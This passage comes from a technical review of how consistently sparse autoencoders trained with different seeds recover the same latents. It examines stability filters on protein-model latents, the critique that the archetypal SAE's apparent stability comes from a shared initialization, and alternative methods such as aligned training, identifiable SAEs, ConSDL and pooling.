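Within a single type of concept, the correlation was only 0.09 to 0.19, so stability mostly separated easy types from hard ones and was little help in finding the better of two latents for similar concepts.

Stability was still useful as a filter. Among 4,881 fairly rare latents, those with a stability of at least 0.5 were 1.97 times as likely as the whole group to recover a known concept, even with amino-acid identity excluded. In a smaller test, a language model had to identify which one of five protein segments did not activate a latent. Nine of the 17 stable latents passed, compared with 17 of all 141 latents.

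A simpler signal, residue precision, did better. It is the share of a latent's active positions that hold its most common amino acid, and measuring it takes only one run. Of the 17 latents with the highest residue precision, 12 passed. But the language model seems to have relied mainly on amino-acid identity, since a simple rule based on the amino acids at the active positions was slightly more accurate than the model (36.3% versus 34.3%, with 20% expected by chance). Jedryszek and Crook also thought of residue precision after seeing results for the same latents. The comparison is a good reason to try a single-run baseline, but it doesn't show that residue precision finds more biologically interesting latents.

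The stability filter discarded some of the most interesting latents. It kept only one of the five that passed the test and matched annotated functional sites. One of those it dropped detected nine of the 23 copies of a three-amino-acid motif in the data, and was active there 114 times as often as on histidines in general. Four latents for zinc-binding sites, one of which had narrowly failed the odd-one-out test, also fell below the cut-off. Jedryszek and Crook looked for a shared subspace in the other runs for these four and the motif latent, but found no sign of one. The average agreement was 0.13, compared with 0.36 for amino-acid latents. Five latents are a small sample, and the result may depend on how the atoms were grouped. Bhalla and colleagues found that latents for the same curved concept often have dissimilar atoms, and that whether latents are active together is a better guide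 to which ones belong together than how similar their atoms are.

Patil, Eshwar and Honnavar (2026), in *PHYSSAE*, argue that the function of latents can be stable even when the atoms are not. They trained SAEs on networks that solve differential equations. Atoms matched between SAE seeds had an average similarity of 0.353, and only 1.5% were above 0.7. By a rough calculation, random dictionaries of that size would score about 0.25. Removing a single latent from the hidden layer changed the solution over a smaller part of its domain than removing a principal component did, and they report that this localization is stable across seeds.

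The atoms clearly agree poorly, but it is unclear whether their function is stable. Patil and colleagues compared localization across separately trained networks, not across SAE runs on the same network. They cite a spread below 0.05 for four of the six equations, but the table they refer to lists spreads of 0.11 to 0.33. Their comparison with control latents is also hard to interpret, because the control latents had more localized effects for four equations by the paper's own definition.

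The test would be easy to pass in any case. The network's output is a linear function of the hidden layer, so removing a latent changes the output at each point in proportion to the latent's activity there. Any latent active in only a small region therefore has a localized effect, whatever it represents.

### Consistency first, or one useful decomposition among several

Song and colleagues want consistency between runs to be an essential criterion for SAEs. They reason that a complete list of indivisible features has to be unique, so there is little point in testing completeness before runs agree. They also think the right design and settings can often prevent inconsistency. Paulo and Belrose draw the opposite lesson from their results. They see a dictionary as one possible, useful way to divide activation space, not as a list of the features the model really uses. Leask and colleagues similarly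 advise trying several dictionary sizes and choosing the one that suits the task.

Some of this dispute is about what people want from an SAE. Someone who claims that a model has no feature for deception, or that a circuit consists of three particular latents, needs other runs to agree. But if the goal is to detect spam, they can test a latent on new text, and it will work equally well even if no other run finds that latent.

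How to interpret disagreement between runs also depends on how networks represent concepts. If the theory of Peng and colleagues holds, disagreement is a sign of wrong sparsity, poor training or too few latents, and Song and colleagues are right to treat it as a fault. If many concepts instead lie on curves, a method could still make all runs choose the same atoms, but the choice would be a convention. Agreement would then save relabelling without showing that the atoms are units the model itself uses. Current evidence supports each account for some concepts. It therefore makes sense to report consistency for every dictionary and to require it for claims about particular latents, but not to maximize it for its own sake.

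### When discarding unstable latents loses real structure

Discarding unstable latents is reasonable when the goal is to summarize what a layer does on typical text, or to use a limited labelling budget on latents that will probably recur after retraining. The masking test suggests that discarding them does little harm on average. The harm can be serious in a search for rare concepts, as the zinc-binding latents show, or when a concept is spread over several latents, because removing some of them may leave gaps in a curve that the full set covers.

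A latent that matters to a conclusion deserves an individual check:

1. Add it to another run's SAE and measure the reconstruction error on the inputs where it is active. If the error falls, the other run missed something.
2. If the error rises, find the latents in the other run that are active on the same inputs, and measure how much of the atom's squared length lies in their span. A high share from a few latents suggests that the other run represents the same thing with different atoms.
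3. Turn the latent's description into a prediction and test it on new data, with independent labels where they exist. For the motif latent in Boltz-1, the comparison with other histidines was especially useful because it showed that the latent did more than recognize an amino acid.

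## Testing a claimed remedy, the archetypal SAE

Checking unstable latents one by one is slow, so a method whose runs agree in the first place would be better. Fel and colleagues try to achieve this by tying every atom to the data. The group argues that because an ordinary SAE's atoms can point in any direction, a small change in the data or the seed can produce a very different dictionary. In their archetypal SAE, each atom is instead a weighted average of activations. Its runs did agree closely, but Brzozowski and Chung attribute this to the runs all starting from the same atoms.

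### How the method builds its atoms

Adele Cutler and Leo Breiman introduced archetypal analysis in 1994. It describes each data point as a convex combination of archetypes, and each archetype as a convex combination of data points. A convex combination is a weighted average whose weights are non-negative and sum to 1. The convex hull of a set of points contains all their convex combinations. In two dimensions, it is the area inside a rubber band stretched around the points. An archetypal SAE keeps its atoms inside the convex hull of the activations. This constraint does not change the encoder, so it can be added to a TopK or JumpReLU SAE.

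One pass through the ImageNet photographs gives over 250 million DINOv2 activations, far too many for each atom to have a weight for every one of them. Fel and colleagues therefore cluster the activations with k-means and use the 32,000 centroids as the rows of a matrix C. The dictionary is then

D = WC

where each row of W holds the weights for one atom. Training adjusts W and the encoder, while C stays fixed.

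Centroids are averages, so they lie inside the cloud of activations, and their hull misses its outer parts. To make up for this, the relaxed version adds a small offset to each atom:

D = WC + Λ, with no row of Λ longer than δ

The strict version has δ = 0. Suppose there are three centroids, (2, 0), (−1, 2) and (−1, −2), and δ is 0.1. According to the published code, the first atom develops like this:

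1. W starts as the identity matrix and Λ as zero, so the first atom is the first centroid, (2, 0).
2. A training step changes the first row of W to, say, (0.9, 0.3, −0.1) and the first row of Λ to (0.3, 0.4).
3. The code replaces negative weights with zero and divides the row by its sum, which gives (0.75, 0.25, 0). The weighted average is 0.75 × (2, 0) + 0.25 × (−1, 2) = (1.25, 0.5).
4. The offset has a length of 0.5, so the code shrinks it to the permitted 0.1, or (0.06, 0.08). The atom is now (1.31, 0.58).

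### The claimed gain, and whether the constraint explains it

In the DINOv2 comparison of 2,000-atom dictionaries, the relaxed archetypal SAE had a stability of 0.927 and an R² of 89.34%, compared with 0.542 and 89.52% for TopK. Its atoms also lay much closer to real activations, as the design intends. Fel and colleagues measured this with an out-of-distribution score, which is one minus the average cosine similarity between an atom and its nearest activation. The relaxed archetypal SAE scored 0.060 and TopK 0.551. This score does not measure whether separate runs find the same atoms.

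Fel and colleagues offer a theorem in support of the stability result. If two data matrices A and A′ differ by at most ε, any two archetypal dictionaries built from them satisfy

‖D − D′‖ ≤ √m · ε + 2√m · ‖A‖

where m is the number of atoms, and ‖A‖ can be replaced with ‖A′‖ if that is smaller. For two runs on the same data, ε is zero and only the last term remains. With n activations of length 1, that term equals 2√(mn). But any two dictionaries with m atoms of length 1 differ by at most 2√m, even if nothing ties their atoms to the data. The theorem therefore allows archetypal dictionaries to differ by more than ordinary ones can, and it can't explain why they would agree.

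Whether the constraint rules out any directions depends on where the data lie. The three centroids in the example average to zero, so the triangle they form surrounds the origin, and an atom can point in any direction if it is short enough. Larger codes compensate for short atoms, so reconstruction does not suffer. If all three centroids are shifted by (5, 0), they become (7, 0), (4, 2) and (4, −2). Atoms in the shifted triangle can only point within 27 degrees of the horizontal axis.

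The same reasoning holds in 768 dimensions. Centred activations have a mean of zero, and so do their centroids when weighted by cluster size. If the centroids span the space, their hull surrounds the origin, so it excludes no direction. With uncentred activations, the hull excludes some directions, but the atoms share the mean activation, which by itself raises their cosine similarities. If Fel and colleagues standardized their activations, as they write, a constrained SAE can learn the same directions as an unconstrained one, and any gain in agreement must come from the training process, including initialization.

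Archetypal analysis, the older method, is not guaranteed to give a unique answer either. *Archetypal Analysis++* (Mair and Sjölund, 2023) points out that the method has local minima and needs a good starting point, and proposes a better way to choose one.

### Plausibility: do atoms match a classifier's directions?

Fel and colleagues also claim that archetypal atoms are better concepts, and they introduce two benchmarks to show it. The plausibility benchmark uses vision models that end in a classifier, which has one weight vector for each class. For c classes with weight vectors v₁ to v_c, the score is

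plausibility = (1/c) · Σᵢ maxⱼ vᵢ · Dⱼ

With all vectors at length 1, a score of 1 means that every class has an atom pointing exactly along its weight vector.

Even a perfect dictionary may score below 1, because the direction an atom adds to the reconstruction can differ from the weights a classifier uses to detect the corresponding class. Suppose "rabbit" adds (1, 0) to the activation and "grass" adds (0.6, 0.8). A rabbit classifier that ignores grass needs weights perpendicular to the grass direction, such as (0.8, −0.6). The correct rabbit atom, (1, 0), has a cosine similarity of only 0.8 to these weights.

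These are some of the scores:

| Model | Atoms | TopK | δ = 0 | δ = 0.1 | δ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt | 512 | 0.17 | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| ConvNeXt | 1,000 | 0.17 | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.15 |
| ConvNeXt | 32,000 | 0.17 | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.56 |
| ResNet | 512 | 0.23 | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.62 |
| ResNet | 32,000 | 0.31 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| ViT | 512 | 0.13 | 0.21 | 0.23 | 0.15 |
| ViT | 32,000 | 0.29 | 0.37 | 0.41 | 0.50 |

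Archetypal SAEs scored higher than TopK SAEs in 80 of 84 comparisons, which covered three models, seven dictionary sizes and four values of δ. The four exceptions are all on ConvNeXt, with 512 or 1,000 atoms and a δ of 0.1 or 1. *Archetypal SAEs* (Fel, Lubana and colleagues, 2025), a post that summarizes the work, states that the relaxed version scores higher than unconstrained SAEs but doesn't mention these exceptions.

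On ConvNeXt, δ = 1 is the worst setting with 512 atoms and the best with 32,000. The Kempner Institute's *Archetypal Sparse Autoencoders (TopK & Jump)*, a documentation page for the authors' software library, uses δ = 1 in its example with 10,000 atoms. Copying that value for a small dictionary could produce atoms that fit the classifier less well than those of a plain TopK SAE.

The TopK baseline on ConvNeXt is also suspicious. Its score hardly changes between 512 and 32,000 atoms, although the best of 32,000 atoms should normally fit a class vector better than the best of 512. The baseline may have been poorly trained, which would exaggerate the advantage of the archetypal SAEs. The benchmark also leaves out DINOv2, the model used for the main stability figures.

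### Soft identifiability: does each object get its own latent?

The soft identifiability benchmark uses the collages of four objects described earlier. There are twelve collections, such as gems, birds and cocktails, each with 2,000 images for training and 2,000 for testing. A vision model turns each image into one activation. The score for object j is the accuracy of its best detector:

accuracy for object j = max over latents i and thresholds λ of P((zᵢ > λ) = yⱼ)

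Here zᵢ is the activity of latent i, and yⱼ indicates whether the object is in the image. For a collection of c objects, a detector that always predicts "absent" scores 1 − 4/c, which ranges from 0.56 for the smallest collection to 0.80 for the largest.

| Model | TopK | Strict archetypal | Relaxed archetypal |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 0.814 | 0.948 | 0.945 |
| ResNet | 0.815 | 0.963 | 0.960 |
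| SigLIP | 0.829 | 0.960 | 0.959 |
| ViT | 0.833 | 0.962 | 0.959 |

The relaxed version scored higher than TopK in all 48 combinations of model and collection. The gap was smallest for cocktails on DINOv2, where the relaxed version scored 0.891 and TopK scored 0.841. A gap this consistent is unlikely to be noise. The strict version scored slightly higher than the relaxed one, so the offset wasn't needed for this result.

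### Training a TopK SAE from the same start

The critique is mainly about step 1 of the procedure above. W starts as the identity matrix and the centroids are the same in every run, so every archetypal run starts with the same decoder. The TopK runs in the comparison did not have this advantage.

Brzozowski and Chung tested how much the shared start matters by giving it to a TopK SAE without any archetypal constraint. For vision, they used the example notebook of Fel and colleagues, which extracts DINOv2 activations from photographs of rabbits. For language, they used layer 6 of Pythia-160M on Wikipedia text. They centred the activations in both cases. Each distance compares the dictionaries of two runs, and lower means closer agreement:

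| SAE and starting atoms | DINOv2 distance | DINOv2 R² | Pythia distance | Pythia R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK, random | 0.433 | 0.573 | 0.200 | 0.937 |
| Archetypal, shared | 0.243 | 0.542 | 0.170 | 0.758 |
| TopK, shared | 0.068 | 0.570 | 0.112 | 0.914 |

With a shared start, TopK runs agreed much better than archetypal runs. Runs of the same method began at a distance of zero from each other, so the last two rows measure how far apart training moved them. The archetypal runs moved further apart, whereas a stabilizing constraint should keep runs closer together.

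Brzozowski and Chung also trained an archetypal SAE with the constraint switched off. As they explain, this makes it the same model as the TopK SAE with the shared start, so the two models' identical results aren't additional evidence.

On Pythia, the archetypal SAE left nearly three times as much variance unexplained as the TopK SAE with the same start (0.242 versus 0.086). Brzozowski and Chung attribute the worse reconstruction to the smaller range of dictionaries that the constraint allows. But on centred activations, the hull probably excludes no direction, so a dictionary as good as TopK's should have been available. Training probably failed to reach it, perhaps because an atom can only move by changing thousands of weights that must stay non-negative. If so, a better training procedure might recover much of the lost reconstruction quality.

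### Starting archetypal runs from different atoms

A shared start can hide a real tendency to converge, since runs that begin together have no distance to close. Brzozowski and Chung therefore also gave each archetypal run its own random weights W and offsets Λ, while keeping the centroids the same. They added these runs to the Pythia experiment described earlier, which tracked nearest-neighbour distances between runs over 50 million tokens:

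| SAE and starting atoms | Distance at the start | Distance at the end |
|---|---|---|
| TopK, random | about 0.87 | 0.17 |
| Archetypal, random | 0.88 | 0.35 |
| Archetypal, shared | 0 | about 0 |

(The starting value for TopK is the chance level for random atoms.) The archetypal runs converged, so the data had some influence on where they ended up, but they finished about twice as far apart as the TopK runs. Brzozowski and Chung describe this as convergence at roughly half the rate, although the distance fell about three quarters as much (0.53, versus 0.70 for TopK). The constraint did not help independent runs find the same atoms in this experiment.

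### How far the critique reaches

The DINOv2 experiment reproduces part of the original result but not all of it. The distances convert to similarities as follows:

| SAE and starting atoms | Fel and colleagues | Brzozowski and Chung |
|---|---|---|
| TopK, random | 0.542 | 0.567 |
| Archetypal, shared | 0.927 | 0.757 |
| TopK, shared | – | 0.932 |

A shared start alone raised the similarity of TopK runs from 0.567 to 0.932, almost the same gain as the one credited to the archetypal constraint. A shared start is therefore enough to explain a gain of that size. But the archetypal SAE in the critique was much less stable than the original, and its R² was 0.54 instead of 0.89, so it isn't a close copy of the model behind the claim.

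The two studies also trained on very different amounts of data. Fel and colleagues trained on ImageNet for 50 epochs, or about 12.5 billion DINOv2 activations. Brzozowski and Chung trained on the activations of a single image class for 20 epochs. Much longer training gives atoms more time to move away from their starting points, so a shared start might matter less in the original setting. Neither study tested this by training a TopK SAE from the original centroids for as long as the original archetypal SAE.

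The language experiments cover one layer of one small model, with no search over settings. For the runs with random starts, Brzozowski and Chung computed 4,096 centroids from 500,000 tokens, or one per atom. The original work used 32,000 centroids for a dictionary of 2,000 atoms, or 16 per atom. More centroids give each atom more points to combine and might make training easier. Each condition also has only one pair of runs. The DINOv2 gap between 0.433 and 0.068 is too large for this to matter much, but the Pythia gap between 0.200 and 0.170 could easily be chance.

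The random start may also have put the archetypal SAE at a disadvantage. Its atoms normally start at centroids. If the random weights were spread evenly over all 4,096 centroids, the centroids would mostly cancel out, and their averages would be less than a tenth as long as a typical centroid. Most atoms would then start near the origin, with directions set by their random offsets. Slow convergence from such a start is weak evidence of how the method behaves when it starts as designed.

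A fairer test would keep W as the identity matrix and recompute the centroids for each run, so that each run has the kind of start the method was designed for but no two runs share the same one. In each run, a TopK SAE should start from the same centroids as the archetypal SAE. If the archetypal runs ended closer together than the TopK runs, the constraint would account for some of the stability.

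The critique's results for shared starts are not fully consistent. In the experiment on 50 million tokens, the distance between archetypal runs stayed at about zero, but in the ablation table it reached 0.170 on the same layer of Pythia. The two experiments used different text, training lengths and distance measures. A nearest-neighbour distance is never higher than a Hungarian one, but the choice of measure could explain a gap this large on its own only if there were many near-duplicate atoms. Whether runs with a shared start stay close during training therefore seems to depend on the setup. Brzozowski and Chung also argue that the offset keeps runs within 2δ of each other, but this holds only if W barely changes, since new weights can move an atom anywhere in the hull.

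The paper and the public code differ on standardization, so it is also unclear whether the activations were centred. Fel and colleagues may not have run exactly that code. If the activations were uncentred, the constraint excluded some directions, and part of the 0.927 may come from the shared mean. The objection about the shared start applies either way.

Fel and colleagues mention a similar trend when they changed 5% or 10% of the dataset instead of only the seed. If they recomputed the centroids each time, this might answer the objection, because the archetypal runs would not have started from exactly the same atoms. But they give no figures for this test and don't say whether they recomputed the centroids. Even if they did, k-means may return similar centroids for datasets that are at least 90% identical.

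As of October 2026, Fel and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply, and no independent group appears to have repeated either study. *Aligned Training* (2026) also concludes that the stability gains come from the shared starting point, but Brzozowski and Chung wrote that paper too. The case against the original claim is strong on the design of the comparison, because anyone can check it in the published code, but weaker on whether the constraint would help at the original scale.

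### What a shared start is good for

Repeatable output is useful even if it comes entirely from the starting atoms. A team might want to retrain an SAE with a different batch order or a longer schedule and keep its labels. If each atom starts at the same centroid as before and moves only a little, most labels will still fit. According to the ablations, a plain TopK SAE does this better than an archetypal one. Using the shared start instead of a random one lowered the plain SAE's R² by 0.003 on DINOv2 and 0.023 on Pythia, so the drop needs checking for each model.

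Only runs that use the same centroids benefit. Another team that clusters its own activations will start from different atoms, and the published results don't show whether its dictionary would match. Sharing the centroids solves this, but so does sharing the trained dictionary, which is simpler if others only want to use the same concepts.

When runs share a start, their agreement is not evidence that the data determine the concepts. In the colour-wheel example, two runs that both start with atoms for red, green and blue will probably both end with them, and only runs with different starts could reveal the equally good alternative. Arguing that a concept is real because it recurs across archetypal runs would therefore require repeating the analysis with independent starts.

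### The quality benchmarks need their own ablation

Brzozowski and Chung tested only the stability claim and leave open whether the archetypal constraint has other benefits, so the gains in plausibility and soft identifiability could be real. But those comparisons have the same confound as the stability comparison, because the archetypal SAEs were both constrained and initialized at data centroids, while the TopK SAEs apparently were neither.

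The initial dictionary could strongly affect plausibility. In a well-trained classifier, the weight vector for a class often points roughly towards the average activation of that class. If k-means puts most rabbit images in one cluster, its centroid may already align with the "rabbit" weights before the SAE is trained. The ResNet scores are consistent with this, since the strict archetypal SAE scored 0.59 with 512 atoms and only 0.61 with 32,000. Plausibility depends only on the dictionary, so scoring the untrained centroids would take almost no compute beyond the clustering.

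K-means alone scored 0.768 for soft identifiability on DINOv2, below the TopK SAE. The centroids could still explain the archetypal SAE's advantage. K-means assigns each image to a single cluster, so it can't represent four separate objects, whereas an SAE that starts from the same centroids can activate several latents at once.

Three additional conditions would separate the explanations:

| Condition | What it measures |
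|---|---|
| Untrained centroids as atoms | How much plausibility comes from clustering alone |
| TopK SAE that starts from the same centroids | How much the start helps without the constraint |
| Archetypal SAE with newly computed centroids in each run | Whether quality and agreement hold up without a shared start |

The TopK condition is the most informative for the collages. If its accuracy on DINOv2 rose from 0.81 to about 0.94, the constraint would be unnecessary on the collages too. If it stayed near 0.81, the constraint would have a real advantage in separating objects, even though it doesn't make independent runs agree.

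## Choosing a method that makes runs agree

Runs that start from the same atoms stay close together. The methods below are meant to make runs end with similar dictionaries even when they start from different atoms. Most of them change how a single SAE trains, while pooling combines the latents of several trained SAEs.

### Aligned training

Brzozowski and Chung, who traced the archetypal SAE's stability to its shared start, propose their own remedy in *Aligned Training*. It concerns the inner product of each latent's detecting vector and atom, which they call the alignment score:

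aᵢ = Eᵢ · Dᵢ

Suppose an activation is s times the atom Dᵢ. Ignoring biases, latent i takes the value s · aᵢ. If the score aᵢ is 1, this value is s, and the latent reconstructs the activation perfectly by itself. If the score is near 0, the latent barely responds to the direction it adds to the output. In existing SAEs on three language models, the scores formed two clusters, and many latents scored near 0.

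On a small Pythia model, a latent's alignment score correlated at 0.65 with its similarity to the closest latent in a larger SAE, and at 0.32 with its automated interpretation score. The alignment score can therefore help flag doubtful latents in a finished SAE without another training run.

Aligned training fixes the score at 1 for every latent. Write u for the atom and v for the detecting vector.

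1. All vectors v with u · v = 1 lie on a flat surface perpendicular to u.
2. Training adjusts an unconstrained vector z. The method moves z along u until it reaches the surface, so v = z + αu for some number α.
3. Substituting this into the constraint gives u · z + α‖u‖² = 1, and therefore α = (1 − u · z) / ‖u‖².

For example, let u = (0.6, 0.8) and z = (1, 0.2). Then u · z = 0.76 and α = 0.24, so v = (1.144, 0.392), and u · v is 1 as required.

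The constraint is much weaker than weight tying, an older technique that makes the detecting vector equal to the atom, because aligned training leaves v free in every direction perpendicular to u. In Brzozowski and Chung's experiments, both methods reduced the number of dead latents, but weight tying worsened reconstruction while aligned training improved it.

Roughly 20% of latents were dead in standard L1 SAEs with about 4,000 latents, compared with almost none under aligned training. Aligned training also improved reconstruction on Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B at three dictionary sizes and four sparsity settings. It adds no settings to tune and very little computation, and it also works with TopK and BatchTopK.

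There is less evidence on stability. For TopK SAEs with 65,000 latents and k = 20 on Gemma, atoms were closer to their nearest neighbours in the other run with aligned training than without it, and this difference grew during training. The paper plots the distances but doesn't give their values. It also doesn't state whether the seeds changed the starting atoms, the data order or both.

Brzozowski and Chung think the constraint helps because it removes a degree of freedom that lets runs with different seeds reach different solutions. But on Gemma, it removes only one of the 2,304 dimensions in which each detecting vector can vary. A reduction in dead latents might explain the gain better, since the standard TopK SAEs had some dead latents in this setting. Comparing only the live latents would test this, and counting near-duplicates would also help.

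Aligned training didn't score best in every comparison. Brzozowski and Chung also combined it with p-annealing, which gradually turns the L1 penalty into something closer to a count of active latents. At the highest sparsity levels, p-annealing alone had slightly better recovered cross-entropy than the combination. On spurious correlation removal (SCR), aligned SAEs scored higher at every sparsity level on Pythia. On Gemma, standard SAEs scored slightly higher up to an L0 of about 110, and aligned SAEs did increasingly better above that. Brzozowski and Chung suggest that alignment helps more when an SAE has to be more selective, but the Gemma result conflicts with this because a higher L0 means an SAE is less selective. Many people use L0 values in the range where aligned SAEs scored lower, but Chanin's audit found that SCR can favour worse SAEs, so this result is a weak reason to avoid aligned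 training.

### The identifiable SAE

*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) starts from classical dictionary learning, which has theorems about when a sparse code is unique. It makes three changes to a TopK SAE. The first two define the identifiable SAE (iSAE), and adding the third gives the iSAE-ME variant.

**Signed codes.** The AbsTopK function keeps the k largest values by magnitude, along with their signs. This lets an SAE represent a direction and its opposite with one atom, using a positive or negative code, whereas an ordinary TopK SAE needs two atoms. However, anyone labelling that latent may have to describe two meanings.

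**A penalty on similar atoms that are used together.** The theory behind this penalty relies on a restricted isometry condition. Let S contain all latents that are active on either of two inputs. For every code z that uses only latents in S, and for some small δ, the condition requires

(1 − δ)‖z‖² ≤ ‖zD‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖z‖²

In other words, the length of a reconstruction has to be close to the length of its code. This prevents two different codes from giving the same reconstruction. Suppose codes z and z′ both reconstruct the same activation perfectly, and S includes every latent that either code uses. Their difference reconstructs zero, so (1 − δ)‖z − z′‖² can't be more than zero. If δ is below 1, the two codes must be equal.

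The classical condition covers every possible combination of latents, which is far too many to check. Nelson and colleagues require it only for combinations that occur in the data. They estimate how far the dictionary is from meeting it with a score that, for atoms of length 1, simplifies to

R = (1/|S|) · Σ (Dᵢ · Dⱼ)², over all ordered pairs of different latents in S

During training, S contains the 2k latents with the largest values for an input before AbsTopK selects k of them. The penalty adds 0.1 times R to the loss.

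**A multistep encoder.** A standard encoder computes its code in one pass. The multistep version refines the code five times:

new code = AbsTopK(S · old code + E(x − b))

Here S is a learned matrix, unrelated to the set S above, that lets the current value of one latent change the value of another. If S is a full matrix, as the equation suggests, it has about 17 million entries for 4,096 latents and over four billion for 65,536. That could make the encoder impractical for large dictionaries, although Nelson and colleagues say their changes scale very well.

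They prove that two SAEs must have nearly the same atoms and codes if both reconstruct well enough and meet the restricted isometry condition, and if the data contain sufficiently varied combinations of latents. After the conference accepted the paper, they tried to verify the proof in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics, and found that one assumption was too weak. The corrected version assumes more about how the strengths of active latents vary.

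The theorem guarantees little at realistic reconstruction errors. If two codes each miss an activation by a distance r, they can differ by up to 2r even with δ = 0. The iSAE's squared error on Pythia is 0.179 for activations of length 1, so r is about 0.42 and the codes could differ by 0.85, nearly their whole length. The agreement in the experiments therefore needs another explanation, perhaps that training tends to favour certain solutions.

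The experiments used 4,096 latents and k = 40, and the seeds changed both the starting weights and the training. Atom agreement below is the Hungarian similarity with signs ignored. Code overlap is the number of latents active in both runs divided by the number active in either, after matching.

| Model and SAE | Squared error | Atom agreement | Code overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M, TopK | 0.166 | 0.813 | 0.398 |
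| Pythia-160M, AbsTopK | 0.177 | 0.873 | 0.631 |
| Pythia-160M, iSAE | 0.179 | 0.858 | 0.526 |
| Pythia-160M, iSAE-ME | 0.148 | 0.797 | 0.375 |
| DINOv2, TopK | 0.217 | 0.836 | 0.519 |
| DINOv2, AbsTopK | 0.235 | 0.862 | 0.524 |
| DINOv2, iSAE | 0.237 | 0.846 | 0.585 |
| DINOv2, iSAE-ME | 0.191 | 0.807 | 0.356 |

On real activations, no single version achieves both the lower reconstruction error and the better stability claimed in the paper's abstract. iSAE agrees better across runs than TopK but reconstructs slightly worse, while iSAE-ME does the reverse. Signed codes alone account for the gain in atom agreement, and adding the penalty slightly reduces it on both models.

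The penalty does reduce similarity between active atoms, as intended. On Pythia, it lowered R from 0.183 to 0.114, close to the value of about 0.10 expected for 80 random atoms in 768 dimensions. On DINOv2, it also raised code overlap, but on Pythia code overlap fell, so making active atoms less similar doesn't reliably make the encoders agree.

Results look much better on synthetic data, where atom agreement rose from 0.606 for TopK to 0.999 for iSAE-ME, but much of the gain from signed codes came from the test's design. The true codes were negative about half the time, so a TopK SAE, which had 4,096 atoms, would have needed 8,192 to represent both signs of the 4,096 true directions.

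iSAE-ME takes somewhat longer to train than TopK. Nelson and colleagues put the increase at 10–15%, but the times they give for 512 million Pythia activations, about five hours instead of four, imply 25%. The penalty itself adds almost nothing.

Choi and colleagues independently tested iSAE without the multistep encoder. On CLIP, with 12,288 latents and about 128 active, its atom agreement was 0.683, compared with 0.558 for TopK. But its single latents were much worse at detecting image classes. Averaged over six datasets, the best latent for each class had an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.24, compared with 0.46 for TopK (1 is perfect). A plausible reason is that a signed latent often combines two concepts. With five latents per class, the difference was much smaller, with iSAE at 0.50 and TopK at 0.53. On the language models, iSAE showed no such loss.

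### Consistent Sparse Dictionary Learning

Choi and colleagues' method, which earlier sections compared with other SAEs, is called Consistent Sparse Dictionary Learning (ConSDL). It has no encoder and instead searches for a good code for each input separately, both during and after training. The idea is that a poor code makes the SAE update the wrong atoms, and that these errors lead different runs to different results.

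Each training step has four parts:

1. **Find a sparse code.** With the atoms fixed, ConSDL looks for the non-negative code a that minimizes ½‖x − aD − b‖² + λ · (sum of the entries of a). It starts from zero and repeats a simple update 30 times. Each update changes the code in the direction that reduces the error, subtracts a small amount from every entry and sets negative entries to zero.
2. **Refit the strengths.** ConSDL keeps the same active latents and adjusts their values without the penalty, which undoes the shrinkage.
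3. **Find near-duplicates.** For each active atom, it finds the most similar atom that is active on the same input. If their similarity is above a set margin, a penalty pushes them apart.
4. **Update the dictionary.** With the codes fixed, it adjusts the atoms and the constant b, then rescales each atom to length 1.

In the toy SAE from the start, the atoms are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), and the activation is (1.3, 1.9). One pass through an ordinary encoder gives the values 1.3, 1.9 and 2.3, which together reconstruct about twice the input. The search with λ = 0.5 instead gives (0, 0, 1.8). The third atom accounts for most of the activation, so using either of the others would add more penalty than it removes in error. Refitting then raises 1.8 to 2.3.

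Choi and colleagues compared ConSDL with six SAE designs on two vision and two language models, using three dictionary sizes and three sparsity levels. They ran each configuration three times with different starting weights and data order. ConSDL averaged 0.84 for atom agreement and 0.78 for code correlation.

The paper's headline gain of 17.6% in atom agreement is relative to the average of all six designs, some of which agree very poorly. The gain over the strongest design was only 1.9%. For codes, the gain was 35.9% over the average and 13.3% over the strongest design. ConSDL's clearest advantage is therefore that both its atoms and its codes agree well, whereas MP-SAE came close only on atoms.

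Even the 1.9% may be partly due to tuning. For ConSDL and the L1 SAE, the researchers considered sparsity settings within 15% of the target L0 and chose the one with the highest product of atom agreement and share of usable atoms. They couldn't do this for the TopK designs because k fixes their L0. Code agreement also depends on how it is measured. For nominally the same CLIP setting, the paper reports a code correlation for ConSDL of 0.66 in one table and 0.74 in another.

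On CLIP with 12,288 latents, about 9,000 ConSDL latents had an average similarity above 0.7 to their matches in the other runs, compared with about 4,000 for an L1 SAE. Nearly all ConSDL atoms were live and distinct, so duplicates don't explain the difference.

Refitting was essential on Pythia. Without refitting or the similarity penalty, the search needed a large λ to reach the desired sparsity. Most atoms died, R² was 0.69 and atom agreement was 0.29. Refitting alone raised R² to 0.92 and atom agreement to 0.84. Adding the similarity penalty removed about 3,200 near-duplicates and lowered atom agreement slightly, to 0.81. This small drop is acceptable because duplicates can be so misleading.

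ConSDL's reconstruction was about as good as that of the other designs, and its probing results were mixed. On CLIP, its best single latent detected image classes better than any other design's. On DINOv2 with five latents, ConSDL scored 0.50 and TopK scored 0.53, a larger gap than the variation between seeds.

The main cost is computation. These times per token are for SAEs with 12,288 latents on Pythia-160M and exclude the language model itself:

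| | Training | Computing a code afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 1.05 microseconds | 0.37 microseconds |
| ConSDL | 10.45 microseconds | 8.22 microseconds |

Training on 500 million tokens takes about nine minutes with the faster method and an hour and a half with the slower one, which is still easily manageable. The slower coding matters more to someone who monitors a model continuously, because it applies to every token for as long as they use the dictionary. Choi and colleagues also haven't shown that the gains hold for models with billions of parameters.

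### Pooling latents from several runs

Gerasimov and colleagues leave the training of each SAE unchanged and select recurring latents afterwards:

1. Train several SAEs from different starting weights.
2. Go through all their atoms and keep one only if its similarity to every atom already kept is below 0.7.
3. For each kept atom, count how many of the runs contain a match.
4. Start a new SAE of the usual size with the atoms that recur most often.
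5. Train it briefly, on about 2 million tokens.

The new dictionary can be more stable than any of its sources. If a latent appears in 80% of runs, one run in five lacks it and may use the space for a much rarer latent, but a pool of ten runs almost certainly contains it.

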